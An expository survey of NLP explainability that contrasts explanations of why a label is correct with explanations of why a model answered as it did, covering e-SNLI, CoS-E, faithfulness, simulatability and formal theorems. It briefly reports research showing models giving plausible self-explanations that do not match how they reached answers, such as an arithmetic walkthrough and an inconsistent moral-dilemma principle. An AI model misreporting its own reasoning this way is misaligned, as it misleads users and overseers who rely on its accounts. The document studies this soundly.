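# Explaining the task versus explaining the model

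## Two questions that an explanation can answer

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word "explanation" both for a statement of why an answer is correct (a task explanation) and for an account of what made a particular model produce that answer (a model explanation). People easily confuse the two, since both are usually a sentence or two of plain English after the word "because". Understanding a task explanation helps someone answer similar questions correctly, while a true model explanation helps them predict what the model will answer, right or wrong.

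In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to write explanations for a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of such datasets, reprints one of the pairs. The first sentence is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track," and the second is "A white race dog runs around his yard." The label is contradiction, and the worker explained, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

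The task here is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. The dog pair's gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as correct, is "contradiction". The pairs and labels come from an older corpus, SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Workers read the caption of a photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the gold label was the one that at least three of the five people agreed on. Individual annotators matched the gold label 89% of the time.

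Even a gold label depends on a convention. Bowman and colleagues required both sentences to describe the same photo. Without that rule, the dog could have raced on Saturday and run around the yard on Sunday, and the pair would be neutral. The worker's explanation omits the rule and uses "not usually", although the instructions for writing the hypothesis called for something definitely false. Such gaps are normal according to *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021), which draws on psychology to argue that everyday explanations always skip steps.

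Still, the sentence about the yard is a fair answer to Camburu and colleagues' question, which was why the two sentences are related as they are. The workers saw the sentences and the label but no model's output, so the explanation would be the same whichever system was run on SNLI, or if none were. It doesn't record how the worker arrived at "contradiction" either, because the worker was given that label.

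*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple text classifier that receives only the hypothesis can pick the right label for about 67% of SNLI, where guessing among the three labels would get about a third. This works because people who write hypotheses on request fall into habits, such as using "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly in contradictions. A hypothesis-only model of this kind might associate "yard" with contradiction and so give the gold label for the dog pair. But it would never receive the word "track", so it could not have compared a track with a yard. The worker's sentence would therefore be wrong as an explanation of the model, though it would still be just as good an explanation of the task.

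Wiegreffe and Marasović describe explanations in this field as answers to the question of why an input "is assigned" a label. The passive verb doesn't identify who or what assigned the label. If annotators assigned it, the answer is a task explanation, and if a model did, the answer should be a model explanation.

### Who writes it and what it is about

People and models can each explain either the task or the model, so sorting explanations by author does not separate the two kinds.

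| | About the task | About a model |
|---|---|---|
| **A person writes it** | The e-SNLI worker: a race track is not usually in someone's yard. | An engineer's fault report: the classifier ignores the premise and treats "yard" as a sign of contradiction. |
| **A model writes it** | A fluent justification: a dog on a race track cannot be in its yard at the same time. | A model's account of itself: "I answered contradiction because the track and the yard are different places." |

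The worker's sentence is a human rationale, an explanation that a person writes or highlights to justify a dataset's correct label. e-SNLI contains hundreds of thousands of these rationales, and CoS-E contains a smaller number for commonsense questions. Camburu and colleagues cite a real example of the engineer's kind of report from earlier work. A classifier separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and inspection showed that it relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". That report explains only the model, because nobody would offer those words as a reason why a text is about atheism.

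Self-explanations, in the bottom row of the table, are texts that a model writes about its own answers. They are hard to classify because the label doesn't show which column a text belongs in. The two examples in the table differ in little except the word "I", and a model can produce that word however it reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, discuss systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to put a model's decision into words. They point out that such a component will learn to write convincing text, but nothing guarantees that the text matches how the model decided.

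Large language models show the same pattern without any separate component. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the computation inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. That method correctly explains why the sum is 95, but Claude didn't use it to reach the answer. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

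Sometimes a model does use the reason a person would give, and then one sentence explains both the task and the model. When the same researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps included the square root of 64, and they found that step represented inside the model. They had to look inside the model to learn that the arithmetic was real in this answer but not in the other, because a reader could not tell from the wording.

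A self-explanation probably contains a little that only the model itself could have supplied. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to report on a target model's internals, including which parts of an input affected the output. With this special training, the target model did better than other models, even more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary self-explanations by giving them to other language models, which had to predict the first model's answers to related questions. The explanations delivered about 30 to 36% of the possible improvement in those predictions. Explanations from a model of a different family that had given the same answer still delivered 28 to 33%, so another model could have written most of the useful content. That content may explain the task rather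 than the model. Or models with similar training may share many of their reasons, in which case the other model's explanation happens to describe the original model too. This comparison can't separate the two possibilities.

People are not obviously better at this. Tan cites classic work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate.

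The distinction is older than language models. Early expert systems, programs that reasoned with hand-coded expert knowledge, explained themselves by printing a trace of their steps. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought this suited the engineers who maintained a system but did little for its users. They proposed that a separate process build the explanation by reorganising the reasoning and adding knowledge of the subject. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, separates the "line of reasoning" from the "line of explanation", and notes that human experts also reconstruct when they explain, filling gaps in memory with textbook knowledge. Research on image recognition later drew the same distinction. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, contrast an introspection, "This is a Western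 Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", with a justification, "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes". They chose to generate justifications because these may be more useful to people who don't know how vision systems work. Later that year, *Attentive Explanations* (2016) repeated the contrast and called for judging justification systems against human justifications, which is reasonable as long as the same standard isn't used to judge introspection.

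### Convincing, accurate, and useful for prediction

Current research mostly describes the difference as one between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation as support for an answer. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output. The worker's sentence about the yard is highly plausible, but its faithfulness depends on the model. It is unfaithful to the hypothesis-only model and would be faithful to a model that did compare the two places. The engineer's report that "the hypothesis contains the word yard" is faithful to the model but not at all convincing as support for "contradiction".

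An explanation can also be plausible when the model's answer is wrong, as Jacovi and Goldberg state explicitly in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). For example, a model that wrongly labelled the dog pair neutral might add that owners of racing dogs often build a practice track at home, and some readers would accept this explanation.

Camburu, the first author of e-SNLI, drew a similar distinction in a later thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which uses "correctness" to mean that an explanation gives the true argument for solving the task, regardless of how any model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because a person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also rule out gold labels,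 which pull the evaluation towards what the model should have done. They worry that a judge might read a convincing explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and take it for the model's actual reasoning.

One way to test an explanation without asking whether it sounds good is to see what it lets someone predict. This needs a counterfactual input, a changed version of the original. In the dog pair, change "on the track" to "on the grass" and leave the hypothesis alone. A simulator, which can be a person or another model, then tries to predict the model's answer to the changed pair. Simulatability is how well simulators do at this. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual procedure: the simulator sees the original input, the model's answer to it and the changed input, and makes a prediction, then predicts again with the explanation added. Mayne and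 colleagues call the difference the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because a simulator who knows the task and assumes that the model is usually right will predict many answers without the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) also allows for changed inputs that are not a fair test because the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. For example, the sentence about race tracks gives no basis for predicting the model's answer on a pair about a man asleep on a bench. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran tests of this type with people and language models as simulators and found gains for both.

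Mayne and colleagues also give an example of a plausible explanation that fails the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, citing the principle that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Many people would accept the principle, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

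### The right answer, the model's answer, and the model's errors

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviews 32 papers that tested whether explanations help people understand a model. It finds that every quantitative measure in them tested how well people could predict one of three things: the right answer, the model's answer, or whether the model is wrong. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model mainly wants the right answer, while a loan applicant may care more about what the model will decide and whether the decision is a mistake.

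For the dog pair and its changed version, with the hypothesis-only model from before, the targets come apart like this:

| Premise | Right answer | Model's answer | Is the model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog runs on the track | Contradiction | Contradiction | No |
| The dog runs on the grass | Neutral | Contradiction | Yes |

Someone who has only the worker's sentence can get the right answer in the second row, "neutral", because a track isn't usually in a yard but grass often is. If they take the sentence for the model's reason, they will expect the model to get it right too. Someone who has only the engineer's report will correctly predict that the model answers "contradiction", but they won't know from the report whether that is a mistake. Unless readers know the model's track record on such pairs, they need to know both the right answer and how the model will answer to predict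 the error.

Predicting an error means saying that the model will be wrong on an input before seeing its answer. Catching an error means recognising that an answer the model has already given is wrong, which requires much less knowledge. A reader who sees "contradiction" next to the sentence about grass needs to know only that the right answer is something else, not how the model works. Chen and colleagues note that when a task has only two labels and the model's answer is visible, catching errors is the same problem as finding the right answer. With three labels the two problems are nearly the same, but a reader who rejects "contradiction" still has to choose between "neutral" and "entailment".

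An explanation can help people catch errors without being about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in the input as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, distrust the ones with highlighted punctuation, and make better decisions than they would without the highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

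## What each kind of explanation can tell a reader in theory

Chen and colleagues built a formal framework around the three things people try to predict: the right answer, the model's answer and the model's errors. They used it to prove that an explanation of the model can help people predict the model's answer. Such an explanation can't help them predict the right answer or the errors unless they already know something about the task.

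### The task, the model and the reader

The framework has three functions, and each takes an input x, such as a pair of sentences. The task function f gives the right answer and the model function g gives the model's answer. The error indicator z compares them:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and z(x) = 0 if f(x) = g(x)

For the hypothesis-only model, z is 0 on the original dog pair and 1 on the version with the grass.

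These functions don't depend on any reader. Readers have their own approximations of them, which Chen and colleagues write as fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ. On the version with the grass, a reader who knows the right answer and expects the model to give it has fᴴ right but gᴴ and zᴴ wrong.

These approximations depend on what the reader already knows or believes about the task, rightly or wrongly. Chen and colleagues call this task-specific intuition. In prostate cancer diagnosis, it includes knowing where the prostate is in a scan and that dark areas may be tumours. It doesn't include general abilities, such as telling the colours of a heat map apart.

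### Knowing the right answer and seeing the model's answer

What is left for a reader to learn depends on whether they know the right answer already and whether they can see the model's.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) distinguishes between models that emulate people and models that discover patterns people don't know. In an emulation task, such as recognising objects in photos, people set the standard and the model learns to imitate them. Natural language inference is also an emulation task, since SNLI's gold labels come from annotators. In a discovery task, the labels usually come from events in the world that people may be bad at predicting, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail. Lai and colleagues treat these as two ends of a continuum, because a model that imitates experts can still teach a novice something.

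Chen and colleagues simplify this by assuming that readers know every right answer in an emulation task but not in a discovery task. That gives four cases:

| | Reader can't see the model's answer | Reader sees the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Emulation task** | Knows the right answer, but has to guess the model's answer and whether it is wrong | Knows both answers, and therefore whether the model is wrong |
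| **Discovery task** | Has to guess everything | Knows the model's answer, but has to guess the right answer and whether the model is wrong |

Judges and doctors who receive a model's advice are often in the bottom right cell. If their decisions improve, it may be because they learned when to distrust the model or because they learned something about the cases directly from its answers. Chen and colleagues point out that experimental data can't distinguish these possibilities without further assumptions.

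### Two theorems about explanations drawn from the model

The theorems cover explanations derived from g alone. One common type highlights the words that most influenced the model's answer. Another gives a similar input for which the model would have answered differently.

Theorem 1 states that an explanation drawn from g can improve readers' knowledge of what the model will answer when they can't see that answer. The proof is that without an explanation, only the input connects the reader's guess to the model's answer. The explanation adds a second connection because it and the model's answer both come from g. The theorem holds for both emulation and discovery tasks.

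The theorem describes what a reader could learn by using all the available information, and many real readers learn less. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested 200 people on an artificial task that nobody could know anything about beforehand. Participants saw line charts with a heat map over the stretch that a simulated AI had used, and predicted which of two classes the AI would choose. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then did 20 without. Even when the heat maps were completely accurate, only some participants did well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

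Theorem 2 is about readers who do see the model's answer. An explanation drawn from g alone can't improve their knowledge of the right answer, or of whether the model is wrong, beyond what the answer itself gives them. In an emulation task, they already know the right answer and can compare it with the model's. In a discovery task, once the input and the model are fixed, the explanation would be the same whatever the right answer was, so it carries no information about the right answer beyond what g contains. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's answer is the best estimate g can provide. Someone who knows nothing about the task should therefore accept the model's answer, with or without an explanation.

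Their example is an alien who can't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. A model labels an article "sports" and an explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with "sports", and can use that to predict how it will label other articles. But the alien learns nothing about what sports are. If the model also labeled a report on a basketball player's tax trial "sports", the alien would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

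A person who reads English would suspect one, because they can combine the highlight with what they know. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The reader can ask whether the highlighted information is relevant, for example when a model uses race to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They can also ask whether it points in the right direction. For example, a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated is probably making a mistake.

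Readers can also learn about the task from an explanation of the model if they work out why the model's pattern holds. Lai and colleagues used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid workers who had imagined their stay. Models learned to treat the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This makes sense because people who invent a stay can name the city but not the details. A reader who realises this has learned something about f, but they had to supply the reasoning themselves. Training people on such patterns helped only a little, as they reached about 60% accuracy without further assistance, while the models were above 85%.

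In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a similar result for the opposite kind of reader, one who knows exactly how inputs, model answers and right answers are statistically related, and who reasons perfectly. This reader gains nothing from an explanation derived from the input and the model's answer, because everything in it follows from what they already have.

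So explanations of this type don't improve the judgement of a reader who knows nothing about the task, or of one who knows everything. They can help readers in between by making it easier to use knowledge they already have. A tired radiologist might overlook a faint shadow on an X-ray but recognise it when a heat map marks it. Guo and colleagues also describe readers who have the right beliefs but act on them unreliably, for lack of time or computing power. These readers can check whether the highlighted features fit what they know to decide how much to rely on the model.

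Chen and colleagues also conclude that complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone, is impossible in discovery tasks unless the person has some task knowledge. The 2026 paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* finds that people always achieve complementary performance if they combine the AI's information with their own in the best possible way. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' conclusion, because the paper assumes that people have their own information about the right answer. The benefit shrinks as that information overlaps more with the AI's.

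### Three readers and 100 sentence pairs

A made-up example shows what each kind of knowledge is worth. A model has to decide whether two sentences contradict each other. It answers "contradiction" exactly when the hypothesis contains a negation, such as "not" or "nobody". Real classifiers can pick up shortcuts like this, though usually messier ones. The model gets 80 of these 100 pairs right:

| | Hypothesis has a negation, so the model answers "contradiction" | Hypothesis has no negation, so the model answers "no contradiction" |
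|---|---|---|
| **The pair is a contradiction** | 40 pairs, model right | 10 pairs, model wrong |
| **The pair is not a contradiction** | 10 pairs, model wrong | 40 pairs, model right |

The original dog pair would be in the top right cell, since it's a contradiction but "A white race dog runs around his yard" has no negation. If the hypothesis were "The dog is not asleep", the pair would be in the bottom left. A running dog is not asleep, but the model would predict "contradiction" because of the word "not".

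We can compare three readers. The first understands English and can judge every pair correctly, but knows nothing about the model. The second, like the alien, knows the model's rule and has a list of negation words, but can't understand the sentences. The third understands English and knows the rule.

| What the reader knows | Model's answers predicted | Errors predicted before seeing the answer | Errors caught after seeing the answer |
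|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the task** | 80 of 100 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| **Only the model's rule** | 100 of 100 | Can't tell which answers are errors | Can't tell which answers are errors |
| **Both** | 100 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A reader who knows only the task expects the model to give the right answer every time. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people who are given no explanation expect an AI to decide as they would. This reader predicts 80 answers correctly and misses all 20 errors. Telling them that the model is 80% accurate doesn't help, because they still don't know which answers are wrong. If they predicted errors on 20 pairs chosen at random, they would find four errors on average, and their correct predictions would fall from 80 to 68.

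The reader who knows only the rule can predict every answer but can't tell whether any of them is right. Ten of the model's 50 "contradiction" answers are wrong, and so are ten of its 50 "no contradiction" answers. Even a reader who knew those figures could only give each answer a 20% chance of being wrong. As Theorem 2 implies, adding the explanation "because the hypothesis contains a negation" leaves that chance at 20%, because the explanation applies to all 50 "contradiction" answers, right or wrong.

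Only the reader who knows both can predict the errors, by finding the pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer. They can also write new pairs on which the model will fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes that researchers do this with real models, using what they have learned about a model's internal mechanism to anticipate its failures and design tests around them.

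Once the model's answers are visible, the reader who knows only the task catches all 20 errors by noticing where their own answers differ from the model's, and knowing the rule as well adds nothing. Task knowledge is therefore enough for checking every answer, but deciding in advance which cases to give to the model also requires knowing how the model behaves.

An explanation's value depends on which of these readers receives it. Most English speakers already know the task, so explaining why a pair is a contradiction teaches them little. Once they are told the model's rule, they can predict all 20 errors instead of none. In a discovery task, people may know neither the task nor the model, so a correct explanation of the task could be more useful because it would let them catch errors.

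Real readers don't know the task perfectly, even when human judgments define the correct answers. Suppose the reader who knows only the task judges 89 of these 100 pairs correctly, about the same rate as SNLI's individual annotators, and that their mistakes are spread evenly. They would catch about 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly object to about nine correct answers, so roughly a third of their objections would be mistaken.

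Catching errors can also teach people to predict them. Someone who looks through the 20 errors in the example might notice that every false "contradiction" involves a negation and that no missed contradiction does, and could then work out the rule without any explanation. The two theorems cover only a reader's understanding of a single input. Chen and colleagues discuss learning over time separately and note that it's often the real goal, for example when developers look for bugs, because knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't help much in fixing the model.

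The example also shows why accuracy at predicting a model can be misleading. The reader who knows only the task scores 80% just because the model is right that often. If an experimenter keeps the 20 wrong answers but only 20 of the right ones, this reader's score falls to 50%, no better than chance, while someone who knows the rule still scores 100%. A balanced test also leaves more room for an explanation to help, because learning the rule could raise the score by 50 points instead of 20. Some experiments with people balance their questions for this reason. Yang and colleagues used 89 images, of which their image classifier got only 30 right, so a participant who always expected the true label would have predicted only 34% of its answers.

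### How well the assumptions hold

Theorem 2 assumes that a model's answer is the best it can give. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested this on factual questions and found that three language models contained more knowledge than they expressed. A score based on a model's internal state ranked possible answers more accurately than any score based on its outputs, by an average relative gap of 40%. In extreme cases, the internal score identified the right answer perfectly, but the model almost never gave that answer, even in 1,000 attempts. An explanation that reported this internal score could help even the alien, as long as someone had first checked that correct answers get higher scores.

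Confidence scores are a more familiar example. Chen and colleagues count them as explanations in their review, and people can use them without knowing anything about the task. If a model's scores are reliable, an answer with 55% confidence is more likely to be wrong than one with 99% confidence. But someone has to compare the scores with correct answers to find out whether they are reliable, so this information doesn't come from g alone. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations. For example, readers of the hotel reviews could learn that the model is right 90% of the time when it relies on the word "Chicago".

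Written justifications can go further, because they may include facts that a reader can check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the model's answer. In one of its examples, a model says whether there is a way through a maze and highlights a path. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can trace the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, if a model says that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted source, a reader can verify the answer from the quotation.

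That would be true even if the model had guessed "Ulm" and found the quotation afterwards. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time, but they think being able to check the answer matters more for a single decision.

These examples don't strictly refute Theorem 2, which is about readers with no task knowledge, because a person checking the maze has to know that paths can't cross walls. But that is far less than they would need to know to solve the maze. Many people can recognise a right answer that they couldn't have found, and dividing tasks into emulation and discovery hides this difference.

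Suppose, using Fok and Weld's numbers, that an image classifier chooses from 1,000 labels and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognise exactly when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept those answers and judge the other images without help. This raises their accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82), even though the classifier is much less accurate than they are.

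Many explanations don't allow this kind of checking. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, there could still be another way through the maze. When the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't show that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld also describe a film review that praises the special effects but calls the film terrible. A model wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise, which does appear in the review but doesn't show that the review is positive overall. Guo and colleagues add that an explanation can help people without letting them verify anything. For instance, a warning that a model is often unreliable may lead them to make better use of their own knowledge.

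Another assumption in the 100-pair example is that someone who knows the task has reliable access to the right answers. In practice, the people who most need a task explanation have a new input whose answer they don't know. No gold rationale exists for it, because nobody has yet established the right answer and written down why it is right. Usually the only explanation available is one a model wrote to support its own answer. If that answer is wrong, the explanation is still an argument for it, as with the earlier explanation about owners who build practice tracks at home.

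Readers benefit from such justifications only if they can tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose the model in the 100-pair example also justified its answers, and a reader who can't judge the pairs alone rejects half of the justifications for the 20 wrong answers. If the reader never rejects a good justification, switching to the other label in those ten cases raises their accuracy from 80% to 90%. But because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong, even a low rate of mistaken rejections can cancel this gain. If the reader also rejects one in eight of the 80 good justifications, they lose ten right answers and are back at 80%.

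A justification also reveals the model's answer, so experimenters who want to know what people learn about the model from it have to ask about changed inputs instead.

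## What the human-written explanation datasets contain

e-SNLI and CoS-E, two of the most widely used collections of human rationales, both consist of task explanations. Their quality varies a lot, and researchers have often used them as examples of how a model should explain itself.

### How workers wrote e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues gave each worker a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label. The worker highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. For a contradiction, workers had to highlight something in both sentences. For a neutral pair, they were allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis. An explanation of an entailment had to cover every part of the hypothesis that wasn't in the premise, but one good reason was enough for the other two labels.

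Each explanation also had to make sense without the premise and hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women." In one good entry, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis describes a mother playing with her daughter. The worker explained the neutral label by writing, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

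The collection software rejected explanations that had fewer than three words or simply copied one of the sentences. Some workers got past these checks with templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which restates the label without giving a reason. Camburu and colleagues searched the whole dataset for explanations close to a list of these templates and had workers replace the matches, which made up about 11% of all explanations. They also graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. The error rate was just under 10% overall but almost 20% for entailment pairs, partly because workers often gave only one of several reasons.

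The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403, so at least one person must have written nearly 2,000. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that a model can pick up the habits of a few prolific writers.

Many of the remaining explanations still follow a pattern. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a later count of 28 common templates, each tied to one label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. They don't think all of these are bad. If the premise mentions a woman and the hypothesis a person, there may be little to say except that a woman is a person.

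### CoS-E and its replacement

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for CommonsenseQA, which is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The first version has 8,560 explanations for questions with three options, and version 1.11 has 10,962 for questions with five. Each explanation comes from one worker, who wrote it after seeing the question, the options and the correct answer.

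The instructions included the question, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the gold label, not a model's prediction. Workers and later readers of the instructions could easily have thought that the workers were explaining a machine's decision.

One question is about why people couldn't understand a drunk man. The correct option is "slurred speech", and the worker explained, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." CoS-E's workers, like e-SNLI's, had to highlight words before writing. The software rejected explanations that were shorter than four words or copied from the question or the options. Rajani and colleagues also replaced explanations that only called the answer the one correct or obvious option, but they acknowledged that many of the rest were noisy.

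Version 1.11 has a more serious problem. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that about 20% of the explanations come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted some of the repeated entries. "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears 529 times, probably because one worker kept pasting it. It has four words, the minimum the software accepted. "Health complications" appears 134 times, including as the explanation for why a "printer" is what you fill with ink to print. Another 522 entries are variants of "this word is the most relevant". Together, these three groups make up about 11% of the dataset.

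Removing the duplicates wouldn't fix everything. For Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, one of the researchers sorted all 1,221 explanations in the validation set of version 1.11 by hand:

| | Gives away the answer | Doesn't give away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds background knowledge** | 82 | 59 |
| **Adds no background knowledge** | 547 | 533 |

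So 88% of the explanations contain no knowledge that would help someone understand the answer. A typical example is "discount shop retail shop", written to explain why you would find a cheap book in a discount store. The 59 in the top right cell are much better. For example, the explanation for why a basketball with a hole in it would no longer be "full of air" is "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it."

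ECQA, a dataset from 2021, has new explanations for the questions in version 1.11. They give reasons for the correct option and against each of the others, so they average about 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of nine. One question is what you wait alongside in a reception area. The CoS-E explanation repeats the question with the answer "people" inserted. The ECQA explanation adds that you can't wait alongside a motel, a hotel, a chair or a hospital.

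Sun and colleagues asked three people to compare the ECQA and CoS-E explanations for each of 120 questions. By majority vote, 86% of the ECQA explanations and 30% of the CoS-E explanations added background knowledge. In another test, people imagined explaining an answer to someone who lacked the background to understand it, and chose between a real explanation and a filler sentence that only combined the question with its answer. They preferred the real ECQA explanation in 73 of 100 cases. For CoS-E, they preferred the real explanation in three cases and rejected both options in 92.

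ECQA's explanations always discuss the correct option first, so a model can learn to pick whichever option comes first without following the reasons. Sun and colleagues trained a model with ECQA explanations for 5% of its questions. It answered 94% of test questions correctly when given the explanations in their usual order, and 77% when they shuffled the sentences.

ECQA's extra sentences are still about the task. They explain why "motel" is wrong, but not what might lead a particular model to choose it.

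### What researchers use the datasets for

Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 explanation datasets on subjects including film reviews, science exams, phishing emails and alleged violations of the law. Some contain highlighted words, and others contain free text or text with a fixed structure. People annotated more than 90% of the datasets. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe all this work as explaining the task's label.

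Researchers use the explanations as extra training data to help models answer more accurately, as examples for teaching models to explain their own predictions, and as a standard for grading the explanations that models write.

Explanations need to be about a model only when they are used to teach models to explain their own predictions. A model being trained to answer better needs correct information about the task. Grading a model's explanations against human rationales also makes sense if the grade is for plausibility, which is how Wiegreffe and Marasović define this use. But as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, learning from human explanations doesn't guarantee that a model's own explanations will match how it decides. The researchers who fine-tuned models to describe their own computations had to measure those computations first, so that the models had correct descriptions to learn from.

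Highlighted words may not be close to a model's reasons, even though they are part of what the model reads. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite experiments in which the highlighted words were often not enough for even a very accurate model to make the same prediction. e-SNLI's neutral pairs were among the worst cases. This is expected, because the workers couldn't highlight the premise, and nobody can tell from a hypothesis alone that the premise leaves its truth undecided.

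### How explanations of labels became explanations of models

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues stated that their image system produced justifications rather than introspection. Later work was less careful about this distinction. Camburu and colleagues presented e-SNLI as a way of "obtaining full sentence justifications of a model's decisions", and Rajani and colleagues wrote that their system produces "explanations to justify its predictions".

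Camburu and colleagues' first system had a classifier and a text generator that shared a numerical representation of the sentence pair. During training, the generator received the gold label and learned to reproduce the worker's explanation. In use, it received the classifier's predicted label instead. The generator had therefore learned what people write when a pair has a given label, and it produced the same kind of text for whatever label the classifier predicted.

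Rajani and colleagues reversed the order by generating the explanation before the answer. One language model, trained on CoS-E, wrote an explanation from the question and the options. A second model then read the question and the explanation and chose an answer, so the explanation could at least affect its choice. When the researchers replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%.

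But a model can choose an answer that contradicts the explanation it is given. For a question about where you can store spare linens near your socks, the first model generated "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens," and the second chose a different option. Rajani and colleagues found many wrong answers in which the explanation contained the correct answer. The sentence about the dresser drawer is a passable task explanation, but it doesn't explain the system's answer because it supports a different option.

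Researchers mostly evaluated such systems by comparing their explanations with human ones, usually with BLEU, a measure designed for machine translation that counts the words and short phrases two texts share. Hase and colleagues point out that when the correct answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation that supports A will score higher than one that supports B, because the human text supports A.

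Suppose a model wrongly labels the dog pair neutral. The explanation "The owner might have built a track in the yard" fits that answer, but only four of its ten words appear in the worker's sentence. The explanation "A race track is not in someone's yard" supports contradiction instead, yet it gets a better score because all eight of its words appear in the worker's sentence.

Grading by hand has the same problem if the graders start from the gold label. In one of Camburu and colleagues' examples, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral and explained that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. Camburu and colleagues gave this explanation zero, while noting that it supports the model's answer. Their overall score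 for this system left out every pair the model labelled wrongly. That is reasonable for measuring task explanations, but it excludes the cases in which people would most want to know what the model was doing.

BLEU is a poor measure even of task explanations. For pairs with three human explanations, Camburu and colleagues scored the third against the other two and got a BLEU score of 22.5. Their model's explanations scored 22.4 against the same two. But when they graded the model's explanations for 80 pairs it had labelled correctly, they judged only 35% correct. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable here and relied on human grading. Hase and colleagues later found no correlation between BLEU and how much explanations helped a simulator predict a model's answers.

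### Whether the rationales help with the task

If human rationales explain the task, they should help models do it, but the early evidence is mixed. Rajani and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 63.8% to 65.5% by including human explanations in its training. Hase and colleagues tried several ways of training on human explanations and found no statistically significant improvement on CommonsenseQA or SNLI.

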